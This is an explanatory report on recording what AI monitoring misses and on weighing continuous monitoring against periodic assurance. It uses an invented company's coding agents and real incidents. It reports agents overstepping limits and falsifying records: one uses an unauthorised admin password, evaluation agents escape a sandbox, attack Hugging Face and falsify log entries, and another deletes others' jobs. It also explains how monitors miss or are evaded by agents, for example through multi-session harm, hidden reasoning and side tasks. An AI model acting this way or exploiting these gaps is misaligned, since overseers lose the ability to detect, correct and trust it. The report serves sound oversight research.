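# Recording what AI monitoring cannot detect, and choosing between continuous monitoring and periodic assurance

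## What monitoring and assurance are, and what counts as a blind spot

Monitoring an AI system means examining its activity for signs of a problem. A monitor can be a simple program, a second AI model or a person. Assurance is evidence and judgement that give someone grounds for confidence in a stated claim, such as that a company's AI agents never access customer data. Organisations that run AI systems use both, but every monitor misses some kinds of problem, and an assessor's conclusion becomes outdated as the system changes. An organisation therefore has to decide how to record what its monitoring cannot detect, and how to divide its effort between continuous monitoring and periodic assurance.

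The field has not yet settled its terms. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts any measurement of a system in working use as monitoring, whether it concerns server uptime, legal compliance or human flourishing. Practitioners at the workshops behind the publication asked "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" and "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and it lists both as open questions. A narrower definition suits the oversight of AI agents, where the worry is that an agent does something harmful and nobody notices.

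### One session, from action to response

Larkfield is a software company, and both it and its figures are invented. Its coding agents are AI models that edit files and run commands by themselves. They work through 100,000 sessions a month, each starting when an engineer gives an agent a task and ending when the agent returns its work. An AI monitor reads the session logs, and four people review what it flags.

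An AI agent sets out to fix a test that fails because a shared server runs an old version of a software library. The agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, uses it to update the library, and reports the task as done. Nobody had given it permission to change the server, and two other teams depend on the old version.

Meanwhile, Larkfield's logging software has stored each command, its output, and the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. A monitor can search that text for signs that the agent intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies and institutes, recommend investing in this technique. They concede that it misses some misbehaviour, as does every other known oversight method.

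At 02:00 on Wednesday the monitor processes the day's logs and flags the session. A reviewer opens the flag at 10:00 on Thursday and decides the problem is real. At 11:30 she reaches the engineer who runs the server, and he changes the password and restores the library.

Larkfield monitors after the fact, meaning that the monitor examines the record of an action once it has taken effect. Live monitoring examines an action before it takes effect, and could have stopped the agent when it tried the password. Frontier AI companies also monitor after the fact, in much the same way as Larkfield, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI. Separate AI models review transcripts of the agents' actions, and people examine the suspicious transcripts and decide how to respond.

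How well such a chain works depends first on **coverage**, the share of an AI system's activity that reaches the monitor. Ten thousand of Larkfield's monthly sessions run on an old server that does not forward its logs, so coverage is 90%. A single figure can hide large differences between kinds of activity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is about the AI developer's own document, lists sampling rates that range from all of some kinds of internal traffic to well under 1% of others.

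The **detection rate** is the share of real problems in the examined activity that the monitor flags. Suppose 20 of the month's sessions contained a real problem, and the monitor examined 18 of those and flagged 12. The detection rate is 12 out of 18, or 67%, but the monitor flagged only 60% of all the problems. A flagged problem may still not reach a person. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag transcripts built to contain an attack, but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer.

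Larkfield's staff could not work out the 67% from ordinary operation, because they know only about the problems they found. They would need seeded tests, in which someone places a known problem in the monitored activity to see whether the monitoring catches it.

A **false alarm** is a flag on activity that turns out to be harmless. If the monitor flagged 400 sessions that month and 12 held a real problem, the four reviewers also had to read 388 false alarms. Larkfield can set the monitor to flag less, but it will then probably miss more real problems. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who operate it or miss critical failures. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes security analysts who face thousands of alerts a day,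 many false, and routinely overlook the ones that matter. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic puts a second filter between its monitors and its staff, and about 50 cases a week reach manual review. The filter saves the reviewers time but may discard a real case.

**Detection delay** is the time from the start of a problem until someone able to act learns of it. For the session with the password, it was 45.5 hours. The monitor took 12 hours to flag the session, and another 33.5 passed before the engineer got the call, so a faster reviewer would have helped Larkfield more than a faster monitor. How much delay is tolerable depends on what an agent can do in the meantime. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, Srikumar and Nguyen report.

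### Two explanations for a quiet month

Suppose that over the next month the monitor flags nothing, or the reviewers clear everything it flags. Either no agent did anything wrong, or an agent did and the monitoring missed it. Larkfield's managers would see zero confirmed incidents in both cases, so they can't tell from that count which one happened.

They need to know what the monitoring would have caught. If seeded tests have shown that the monitor flags nearly every misuse of a password, a month without password alerts is good evidence that no misuse took place, and anyone who knows the detection rate can calculate how strong that evidence is. But if nobody at Larkfield knows whether the monitor would notice an agent copying source code to an outside website, a lack of alerts about copying is very weak evidence that none took place.

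A blind spot is a kind of problem that the monitoring would usually miss if it occurred. Larkfield's monitor missed six of the 18 problems it examined. Those six could be isolated misses of kinds it usually catches, in which case an agent that repeats the behaviour will probably be caught before long. Or all six could be of one kind, such as an agent spreading a harmful change over several sessions that each look innocent. The monitor would then keep missing that behaviour however often it recurred. The detection rate is 67% either way, so readers cannot tell from the rate alone whether the monitor has a blind spot.

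Anthropic's monitoring had a long, misleading silence of this kind. The company uses classifiers, small automated detectors, to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate them. About 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges in that time. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so nothing reached any reviewer.

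Afterwards Anthropic had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search suggests that little had gone wrong, which the eleven months of silence could not show. But it was possible only because Anthropic still had the transcripts, and it can miss misuse too.

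### Known, suspected and unknown blind spots

Some blind spots are known. Larkfield's engineers know that, because of the old server, the monitor will miss any problem in those 10,000 sessions. They can fix the gap, or accept it and tell the people who rely on the monitoring.

Other blind spots are only suspected. The monitor reads one session at a time, so the reviewers have good reason to think it would miss harm that an agent spreads over several sessions, but nobody has checked. A seeded test would show whether it does. Until someone runs one, the accurate entry in Larkfield's records is "suspected, untested".

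Unknown blind spots are those that nobody has thought of. An organisation cannot list them, but it can judge whether it is likely to have any, mainly from how it found the last one. Anthropic wrote that the discovery of its eleven-month gap pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" (quoted in The Next Web). It had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open. New blind spots can also open in monitoring that used to work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that developers do not routinely track many of the properties of AI models on which oversight depends, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

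Sometimes people discover a blind spot only after it has led to damage. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted many other jobs. People learned that the agents were there only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record to check.

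### Assurance about the system and assurance about the monitoring

Larkfield's customers may want assurance that the coding agents do not use passwords that nobody gave them. That is a claim about the AI system. A claim about the monitoring would be that if an agent did use such a password, the monitor would flag it nine times in ten, and an engineer would know within two days. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, because agents could behave perfectly under a useless monitor or misbehave every day under an excellent one.

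The two claims are still connected, because Larkfield relies on the claim about the monitoring, tested or not, if it offers its quiet months as evidence about the agents. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), in *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025), tells internal auditors to test management's own monitoring as well as the business it covers. AI developers have also begun to let outsiders test their monitoring. Early in 2026 a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is.

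### How often someone looks, and whom they answer to

People who debate "continuous or periodic" oversight are usually comparing an automated monitor that the company runs itself with an outside auditor who comes once a year. These arrangements differ in both frequency and independence. Continuous monitoring runs all the time or at very short intervals, while periodic assurance is a bounded examination repeated at intervals, such as a yearly audit. Independent assurance comes from people who do not answer to those responsible for the system they examine. Frequency and independence can vary separately, so Larkfield could arrange any of the four combinations.

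| | Answers to the head of engineering | Does not answer to the head of engineering |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous** | The AI monitor and its four reviewers | Internal auditors who report to the board and run their own automated checks on the logs every day |
| **Periodic** | A review of the agents' permissions that the engineers carry out each quarter | A yearly audit by an outside firm |

All four combinations exist outside the example. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, is continuous but not independent, because it runs automatically and belongs to the developer. The company's risk reports of February and August 2026 are periodic self-assessments. The clearest model of continuous and independent checking comes from the IIA, which uses "continuous monitoring" only for management's work and "continuous auditing" for ongoing, technology-based checks by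 an internal audit function that is separate from management. An outside evaluator who works inside a developer without a fixed end date would also come close to this combination.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is periodic and independent. METR assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, and tentatively plans to repeat the exercise late in 2026. Independence, like frequency, is a matter of degree, and METR describes the limits of its own. The companies could not veto publication, but each could withdraw silently partway through and could redact non-public information about itself.

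The distinction matters because more monitoring cannot make up for a lack of assurance, or vice versa. If Anthropic's staff had checked their list of flags every hour for those eleven months, they would have found it empty each time, because the fault was in what fed the list. A reviewer who started from the raw transcripts, or who asked which traffic never reached the classifiers, might have found the gap in a single visit. But a yearly review would not have helped Larkfield on the Tuesday when the agent found the password.

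### Why the question became pressing in 2026

By 2026 AI developers were giving agents a growing share of their internal work, including safety research and the training of new models. According to GovAI, developers came to rely on other AI models to catch agents that abused their access. The share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. METR concluded that agents inside four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not to make it highly robust. Anthropic reported more thorough monitoring after its own security incidents that year. Outsiders had little way to judge how much such monitoring would catch, because as far as GovAI knew, only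 Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their after-the-fact monitoring, and neither had published enough for anyone else to assess it.

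## Where monitoring misses problems

Larkfield's managers can learn that an agent misused its access only if the session reaches the monitor, the log contains the relevant command, the monitor flags that command, and a reviewer judges the flag correctly while someone can still act. The process can fail at any of six stages.

| Stage | How Larkfield could miss an agent that uses access nobody gave it |
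|---|---|
| Connection | The agent works on the old server, which does not forward its logs |
| Logging | The log contains the name of a script the agent ran, but not the commands inside it |
| Content | The log shows the password in use, but not whether an engineer had agreed to it in conversation |
| Detection | The monitor recognises the misuse of passwords, but not of other kinds of access key |
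| Review | The reviewer believes the agent's explanation that the update was routine, and closes the flag |
| Timing | The reviewer confirms the problem after the agent has deleted a customer's data |

How to fix a gap in monitoring depends on the stage where it occurs. A better detector still can't find problems in logs it never receives, and faster detection doesn't help if the reviewer dismisses the flag.

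An incident in July 2026 involved failures at several of these stages. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The agents ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating it for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

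### Activity nobody connected to the monitor

Organisations usually attach a monitor to a particular product, server or group of users, so it misses activity that starts anywhere else until someone extends its coverage. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it had concentrated them on internal coding agents, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in research evaluations. OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI revised the system after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

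Monitoring can also miss work questions that employees put to an AI service through their personal accounts. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that employers often don't know who is using which system.

Companies can also miss problems when information isn't shared between them. A developer may not know how its customers use a model unless those customers monitor their use and report back, and the customers cannot see the data and components behind the model. Rao and colleagues describe this information sharing as immature. Activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers can also prevent sharing. People who want to report an incident are often unsure where to send the report. Other customers may already have seen Larkfield's model misuse passwords, but Larkfield might never find out.

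Comparing counts from two separate sources can reveal activity that isn't connected to the monitor. If the model developer bills Larkfield for 100,000 sessions and the monitor has read 90,000, somebody needs to find the other 10,000. This check misses personal accounts because they don't appear on Larkfield's bill.

### Events missing from the log

Logs can omit events even when a system forwards them intact. Agents often work across several machines, each with its own log, and someone has to combine the logs. Rao and colleagues list this fragmentation as a barrier to monitoring. They cite research which found that communication delays in large systems make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant.

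Even the investigators of the July incident had incomplete records. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run, and many were missing a small part of what the agent had done. Agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, although every instance the investigators saw was small. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if they concern different records or different attempts.

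An event missing from the logs may still leave a visible effect. If the library on Larkfield's shared server changed version on Tuesday but no log contains a command that changed it, either a person changed it without recording the change or the agents' logs are incomplete.

### Facts a log cannot contain

Even a complete log omits some facts, including the true outcome of the agent's work. An agent may report that it has repaired a fault, and the tests may pass, but people might learn whether the repair works only weeks later, when customers use the software. **Ground truth** is the verified answer against which people can check a system or its monitor. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers, list the lack of ground truth as one barrier to monitoring systems in use. They cite research that describes it as often late, costly or entirely unavailable. Without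 it, Larkfield can count its monitor's flags but cannot tell how often the monitor is right.

The user's intention is often missing as well. A request to list every account with a weak password could come from an administrator or from a thief. Anthropic has a tool called Clio for studying how people use its models. According to Rao and colleagues, Clio's developers acknowledge that it cannot definitively determine the intention behind a request.

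A log also lacks any reasoning that the model did not write down. An agent that deletes a failing test may have found that the test was wrong, or it may be concealing a fault in its own code. The command is the same in both cases. The chain of thought might distinguish them, but only if it includes the model's actual reason. *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor's (2026) summary of a UK AISI report of the same name, describes monitoring actions alone as a minimum that works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating but is not sufficient by itself.

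When competent reviewers read the whole record and still disagree about what happened, the record probably lacks the deciding fact. A more capable detector won't help, and someone has to get the fact elsewhere, perhaps by asking the engineer whether she gave permission. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed.

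### Problems the detector does not recognise

People tell a detector what to look for through rules, training examples or written instructions. If they define the problem too narrowly, the detector will miss real cases even in activity it has examined in full. Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to search their transcripts for agents interested in tampering with the record, and found this interest in at least 20% of agents. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%. A separate search for falsified entries identified 96 transcripts, but the investigators found several cases it had missed.

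UK AISI had the same difficulty with a monitor meant to detect AI models cheating in its tests. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by trying it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. They treat its counts as lower bounds, which seems right. The estimate of what it missed is also limited, because the examples include only cheating that people recognised.

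A detector may also miss problems because it examines too little at a time. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that code review evaluates individual changes, not their combined effect on security. Larkfield's suspected blind spot for harm spread over several sessions is similar, since ten sessions that each slightly widen an agent's permissions could all pass.

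Larkfield would discover this kind of failure when a customer or an engineer reported a problem in a session that the monitor had examined and passed. Searching old sessions for similar cases would then show whether the monitor has a blind spot.

### Flags the reviewer misjudges

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI's staff to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to the hacking evaluation. They saw agents using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

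The agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before and carried on until it broke down on 4 July. Responders then found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline. But the incident response leaders still did not understand the significance of the message board, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

In June the detector worked and the responders identified what caused the alert, but they misjudged how serious it was, perhaps because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. An earlier signal came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly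 that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

A coding agent that submits its work for review usually attaches an explanation of what it did and why, and this explanation can mislead the reviewer. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, an article on the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, describes how reviewers tend to accept the agent's stated intent, which makes even a sharp reviewer less independent. The researchers identified this hazard by analysis and did not measure how often it occurs. Larkfield could check for it by giving a sample of closed flags to a second reviewer who sees neither the first verdict nor the agent's explanation. Frequent disagreement between the two reviewers would be a warning sign.

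### Alerts that come too late

Agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. The last meaningful attack came on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether any OpenAI data was affected.

OpenAI's response began with an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff began stopping the evaluation that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely attackers.

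By then nine days had passed since the first extraction of data, and the attack had lasted less than three days. If the problem began on 8 July, when the agents reached the public internet, detection took twelve days. Wijk and colleagues use the transcripts to support the dates of the attack, but their remit did not include OpenAI's investigation process, so the account of 19 and 20 July relies on OpenAI's own report.

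Delay can make an otherwise effective response fail. Stopping the evaluation on 10 July would probably have prevented the attack, but by 19 July, stopping it could only limit further damage. Carlucci and colleagues raise this concern about monitoring with a delay of about 30 minutes, because agents act so quickly. Help Net Security notes that at that speed, a risk score can arrive after a colleague has merged the agent's code into the company's software.

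OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity. A paged team must pause the activity if it cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 11 July, working Hugging Face credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first extraction of data. Larkfield could compare the time of each past alert with when the damage became irreversible. It should also count the problems it first heard about from outsiders, because its own alerts for those came too late or not at all.

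### A monitor with the agent's own weaknesses

Larkfield's monitor missed six of the 18 real problems it examined. Suppose the company adds a second monitor that also catches two-thirds of problems. If the second monitor's misses are independent of the first's, it should catch about four of those six and leave two. But if both monitors miss the same cases, all six remain undetected, and Larkfield has paid for a second monitor without catching any more problems.

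The second outcome is more likely when the monitors use the same AI model, and the same applies to a monitor and the agent it watches. Models from one family have learned from much the same material, so code that the agent wrongly treats as safe may also pass the monitor. Help Net Security describes a slower version of this problem. As agent-written code, tests and documentation accumulate, agents consult them for the next task and reviewers use them to judge what is normal. Any consistent blind spot in the agents then ends up in the tests that should expose it.

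There is little direct evidence on how much it matters when a monitor shares weaknesses with the model it monitors. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts of an incident involving GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and it was often unreliable. They attribute the cases it missed mainly to the complexity of the material, so the episode does not show that shared weaknesses were to blame. Larkfield could test for such weaknesses by running a monitor built on a different developer's model over the same sessions. If the new monitor repeatedly caught one kind of problem that the old one missed, the old one would have a blind spot, whatever its cause.

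### A monitor that lags behind the model

When Larkfield gives its agents a new model, their behaviour changes the same day. Until someone updates the monitor's rules and thresholds, it checks the new model against behaviour expected of the old one. The mismatch is greater if staff receive a model before testing is complete, or before anyone has built monitors suited to it, as Help Net Security reports. Carlucci and colleagues define the general hazard as safeguards that do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.

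Training can also change a model's behaviour. OpenAI reviewed part of a training run for the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and found that the model tried to probe systems outside its assigned task more often as the run went on. Monitoring thresholds that suited the start of the run could therefore have been wrong by the end.

Staff would need an accepted measure of **drift**, the gradual change in a system's inputs or behaviour, to know when a monitor needs adjusting. The practitioners at the workshops had none. They asked Rao and colleagues how to detect that a model has become stale and whether anyone had established a baseline for its performance. They also wanted agreed thresholds for how much deviation should trigger a review. Rao and colleagues did not measure how common each concern was.

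A sudden change in the number of flags on the day a model is replaced is a useful sign, but it can have more than one cause. If flags at Larkfield fell from 400 a month to 150, the new model might be behaving better, or the monitor might no longer detect its mistakes. Seeded tests with the new model could help show which.

### How reasonable decisions weaken monitoring

A company can lose its ability to detect problems even when nobody makes an obvious mistake. Carlucci and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI, looked for such dangers in the internal use of coding agents. They used public documents to describe a generic AI developer that already had logging, automated flags and human review. They then applied three methods from systems safety, a field that industries such as aviation and nuclear power have drawn on for decades.

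STECA is a method for finding gaps in a planned system of control. Researchers applied it to published safety frameworks and related documents, and found about 50 points where the plan was incomplete or inconsistent. Companies publish a fair amount about access controls and monitoring, but much less about who is responsible for them. The public documents do not identify who can pause or restrict a model, or who keeps the access policy up to date. They name a role that can temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but none that can reduce it. Companies may have such people internally, as the researchers acknowledge, but outsiders cannot check.

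With STPA, the researchers examined how a control action could become unsafe, for example because the feedback behind it arrived late. With FRAM, they traced how small variations in everyday work add up, and found a gradual loss of safety margin. Help Net Security illustrates this with ordinary decisions: managers grant one more exception to the permission rules, review requirements stay the same while the volume of code rises, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. Removing such a rule is harmless if the problem never occurs, but if the problem does occur and the rule fails to catch it, staff have also removed the evidence of a blind spot.

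Carlucci and colleagues call their results exploratory and expect that other analysts using the same documents would produce a different list of hazards. FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people doing their best under pressure, and that assumption fails if an agent is actively working around its controls. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence that these gaps can arise than it is that any particular company has them.

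### Whether monitoring is becoming harder

Monitoring may also weaken because AI models change. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined this in *Loss of Oversight*, written for UK AISI in May 2026. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature and did their own analysis. For each of five sources of evidence about a model, including its behaviour, chain of thought and internal computations, they asked which properties oversight depends on and how these could disappear. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention.

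Taylor's summary mentions more than twenty ways this could happen. Today's models often reason in readable text and store their memories as text. Future systems might keep memories in a numerical form that people cannot read, or continue to learn between sessions, so that the model in use differs somewhat from the one staff tested. Methods that inspect a model's internal computations could eventually compensate, but they are not yet mature enough. The experts disagreed on important points, including whether models that reason without text will become dominant. Taylor himself is fairly positive about the present. He thinks people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, for example by reading the chain of thought.

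The May report was largely a forecast based on judgement. UK AISI then tracked the same properties when it tested frontier models before release. Its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of them were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The forecast and the tests come from the same institute, so confirmation from another group would strengthen the finding. If the trend is real, Larkfield's detection rate could fall from one model to the next even if its staff changed nothing in the monitoring.

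## Measuring what a monitor misses

Larkfield's staff would notice such a fall only if they measured detection regularly. The figure they need covers the whole route from an agent's action to a person who can respond. They can calculate it by multiplying three shares:

**overall detection = coverage × share of problems flagged × share of flagged problems that reviewers escalate**

Reviewers escalate a flag when they pass it to someone who can act on it. Each share applies only to the problems that got through the step before.

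Suppose Larkfield has connected its old server and improved its monitor. Coverage is now 99.9%, the monitor flags 80% of the real problems it examines, and reviewers escalate 70% of the real problems among the flags. Overall detection is 0.999 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 0.56, so Larkfield misses about 44% of problems even though its monitor reads almost everything. Out of 1,000 problems, one never reaches the monitor, the monitor passes about 200 as harmless, and reviewers wrongly close about 240.

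Larkfield can also use these numbers to decide what to fix. Connecting the last 0.1% of sessions would leave overall detection at 56%. A monitor that flagged 90% of problems would raise it to 63%, and reviewers who escalated 90% of flagged problems would raise it to 72%.

The 99.9% is a share of sessions, but the formula requires the share of problems that reach the monitor. The two are equal only if problems are as common in unmonitored sessions as in monitored ones. If half of Larkfield's problems arose in the unmonitored 0.1%, overall detection would be 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.70, or 28%. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI as a real case of high coverage with a serious gap elsewhere. The company had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the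 attack on Hugging Face.

An overall figure can also conceal a blind spot. Suppose Larkfield's problems are half misuse of passwords and half copying of source code to outside websites:

| Kind of problem | Reaches the monitor | Flagged | Escalated | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of passwords | 99.9% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Copying of source code | 99.9% | 60% | 37% | 22% |
| Both together | 99.9% | 80% | 70% | 56% |

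Larkfield started with the bottom row. Its managers could not tell from that row that agents can usually copy source code undetected.

The formula also counts a problem as detected even if the reviewer escalates it after the damage is done. Larkfield could count only the escalations that arrive early enough to help. If half of all escalations did, useful detection would be 28%.

### Seeded tests and the rule of three

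A Larkfield security engineer can find out what share of problems the monitor flags by planting some. She records a session in which an agent uses a password without permission and adds it to the ordinary stream of logs without telling the reviewers. She notes whether the monitor flags it, whether a reviewer escalates it and how long each step takes, then tells the reviewers it was a test before anyone shuts down a server. Handing the log straight to the monitor would not test coverage or review, so she should run some of the test sessions on each of the company's servers, including the old one.

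OpenAI and Anthropic test their after-the-fact monitoring in a similar way, with constructed transcripts that GovAI calls synthetic attacks.

Suppose the engineer runs 60 tests and the monitor flags every one. Its miss rate could still be above zero, because a monitor that misses a few problems in a hundred can flag all 60 by luck. A monitor with a 5% miss rate would do so with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, and one with a higher miss rate would do so even less often. The upper limit on the miss rate is therefore about 5%, with 95% confidence.

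The shortcut for this calculation is the **rule of three**, which divides three by the number of tests when none of them produced a miss. Sixty tests give a limit of 3/60, or 5%. Larkfield would need about 300 tests without a miss to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

The rule applies only when the monitor misses no tests. If it flagged 48 of the 60 tests, the best estimate of its detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 89%. Larkfield's overall detection could then be from 48% to 62%, even if the figures for coverage and review were exact.

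Splitting the tests among several kinds of problem makes the miss rate for each kind less certain. If the engineer tried six kinds ten times each and the monitor flagged every test, the upper limit on the miss rate for any one kind would be about 26%. The tests also need to differ, since 60 copies of one session with the file names changed provide little more evidence than one test.

Tests with planted problems show only how well a monitor detects problems like those planted, however many tests are run. Anthropic tested a monitor that watches its models during training, using known examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing the task properly. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitor reliably detected around 90% of them. The 90% figure doesn't measure how well the monitor would detect tricks that Anthropic has yet to recognise. Planted problems may also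 be easier to spot than real ones, because the person who writes them wants the offence to be clear.

### Planted side tasks

In January 2026 METR published early results from SHUSHCAST, an evaluation that measures how often AI monitors notice an agent doing something other than its assigned work. The researchers gave each agent a main task, such as finding the number of votes cast in an Austrian election, and a side task to complete without alerting the monitor. There were six main tasks and nine side tasks. Some side tasks were harmless, such as counting the odd numbers in a list, while others looked more like sabotage, such as installing a software package with a severe vulnerability.

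Each monitor was another AI model that received the main task and a transcript of the agent's work, but not the side task, and estimated the probability that the agent had pursued something else. METR also ran the agents on main tasks alone and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of those runs. This gave every monitor the same false alarm rate, so the researchers could compare how many side tasks each one caught.

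METR tested how much visible reasoning helps monitors by hiding the agent's chain of thought in some runs. When GPT-5 worked at high reasoning effort and completed its side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time with its reasoning hidden and 80% with it visible. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%. METR suggests that the difference may have been small because the monitors saw summaries of Claude's reasoning, or because they caught Claude so often without seeing its reasoning. These rates are averages over all the monitors, including weak ones, so they understate what the best monitors could do.

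Detection improved with the monitor's capability and worsened with the agent's. METR measures capability by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, agents tended to succeed undetected more often the further their time horizon exceeded the monitor's. If Larkfield upgrades its agents and keeps its old monitor, it should expect to miss more. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), an article on a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch, so the same concern applies there.

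Larkfield can't simply adopt METR's catch rates. At METR's 5% false alarm rate, 100,000 sessions would give Larkfield's four reviewers about 5,000 false alarms a month, compared with the 388 they read now. Larkfield's monitor flags only about 0.4% of harmless sessions, and METR's monitors would probably have caught fewer side tasks at such a strict threshold.

The results are also less precise than they look. METR set some thresholds using about 120 innocent runs, so roughly six of those runs determined each threshold, and the widest confidence intervals were about 50 percentage points across. When a transcript was too long for a monitor to read, METR counted it as a miss. METR first reported that visible reasoning raised the catch rate for GPT-5 by more than 50 points, then corrected this to 28 in July 2026.

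The agents rarely tried anything clever, and METR had not trained or prompted them to perform at their best. Visible reasoning may also help a monitor less with newer models. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought.

### Two searches of the same logs

Larkfield can also use real problems to estimate how many its monitor misses, by searching the same logs with a second monitor. Suppose Larkfield's monitor and one built on another developer's model both search three months of logs. After people check the flags, Larkfield's monitor has found 40 real problems and the second monitor has found 30, including 20 that both found.

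The second monitor found 20 of the 40 problems on Larkfield's list, which suggests that it finds about half of all problems. If the 30 it found are half the total, there were about 60. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different problems, so about 10 are on neither list. In general, the estimated total is the two counts multiplied together and divided by the overlap, which here is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

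With such small numbers, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 50 to 70. More seriously, the method assumes that the two monitors miss problems independently. If they share weaknesses, the overlap is larger than it would be by chance, and since Larkfield divides by the overlap, its estimate of the total is too low. In an extreme case, the logs might contain another 30 problems of a kind that neither monitor can recognise. Larkfield would still get counts of 40, 30 and 20 and conclude that it had missed about 10 problems, when it had missed 40.

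OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. When the overlap is complete, the formula gives an estimate of zero unseen problems. GovAI objects that the result means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. The objection seems right, because employees and the monitor could both be missing everything subtle.

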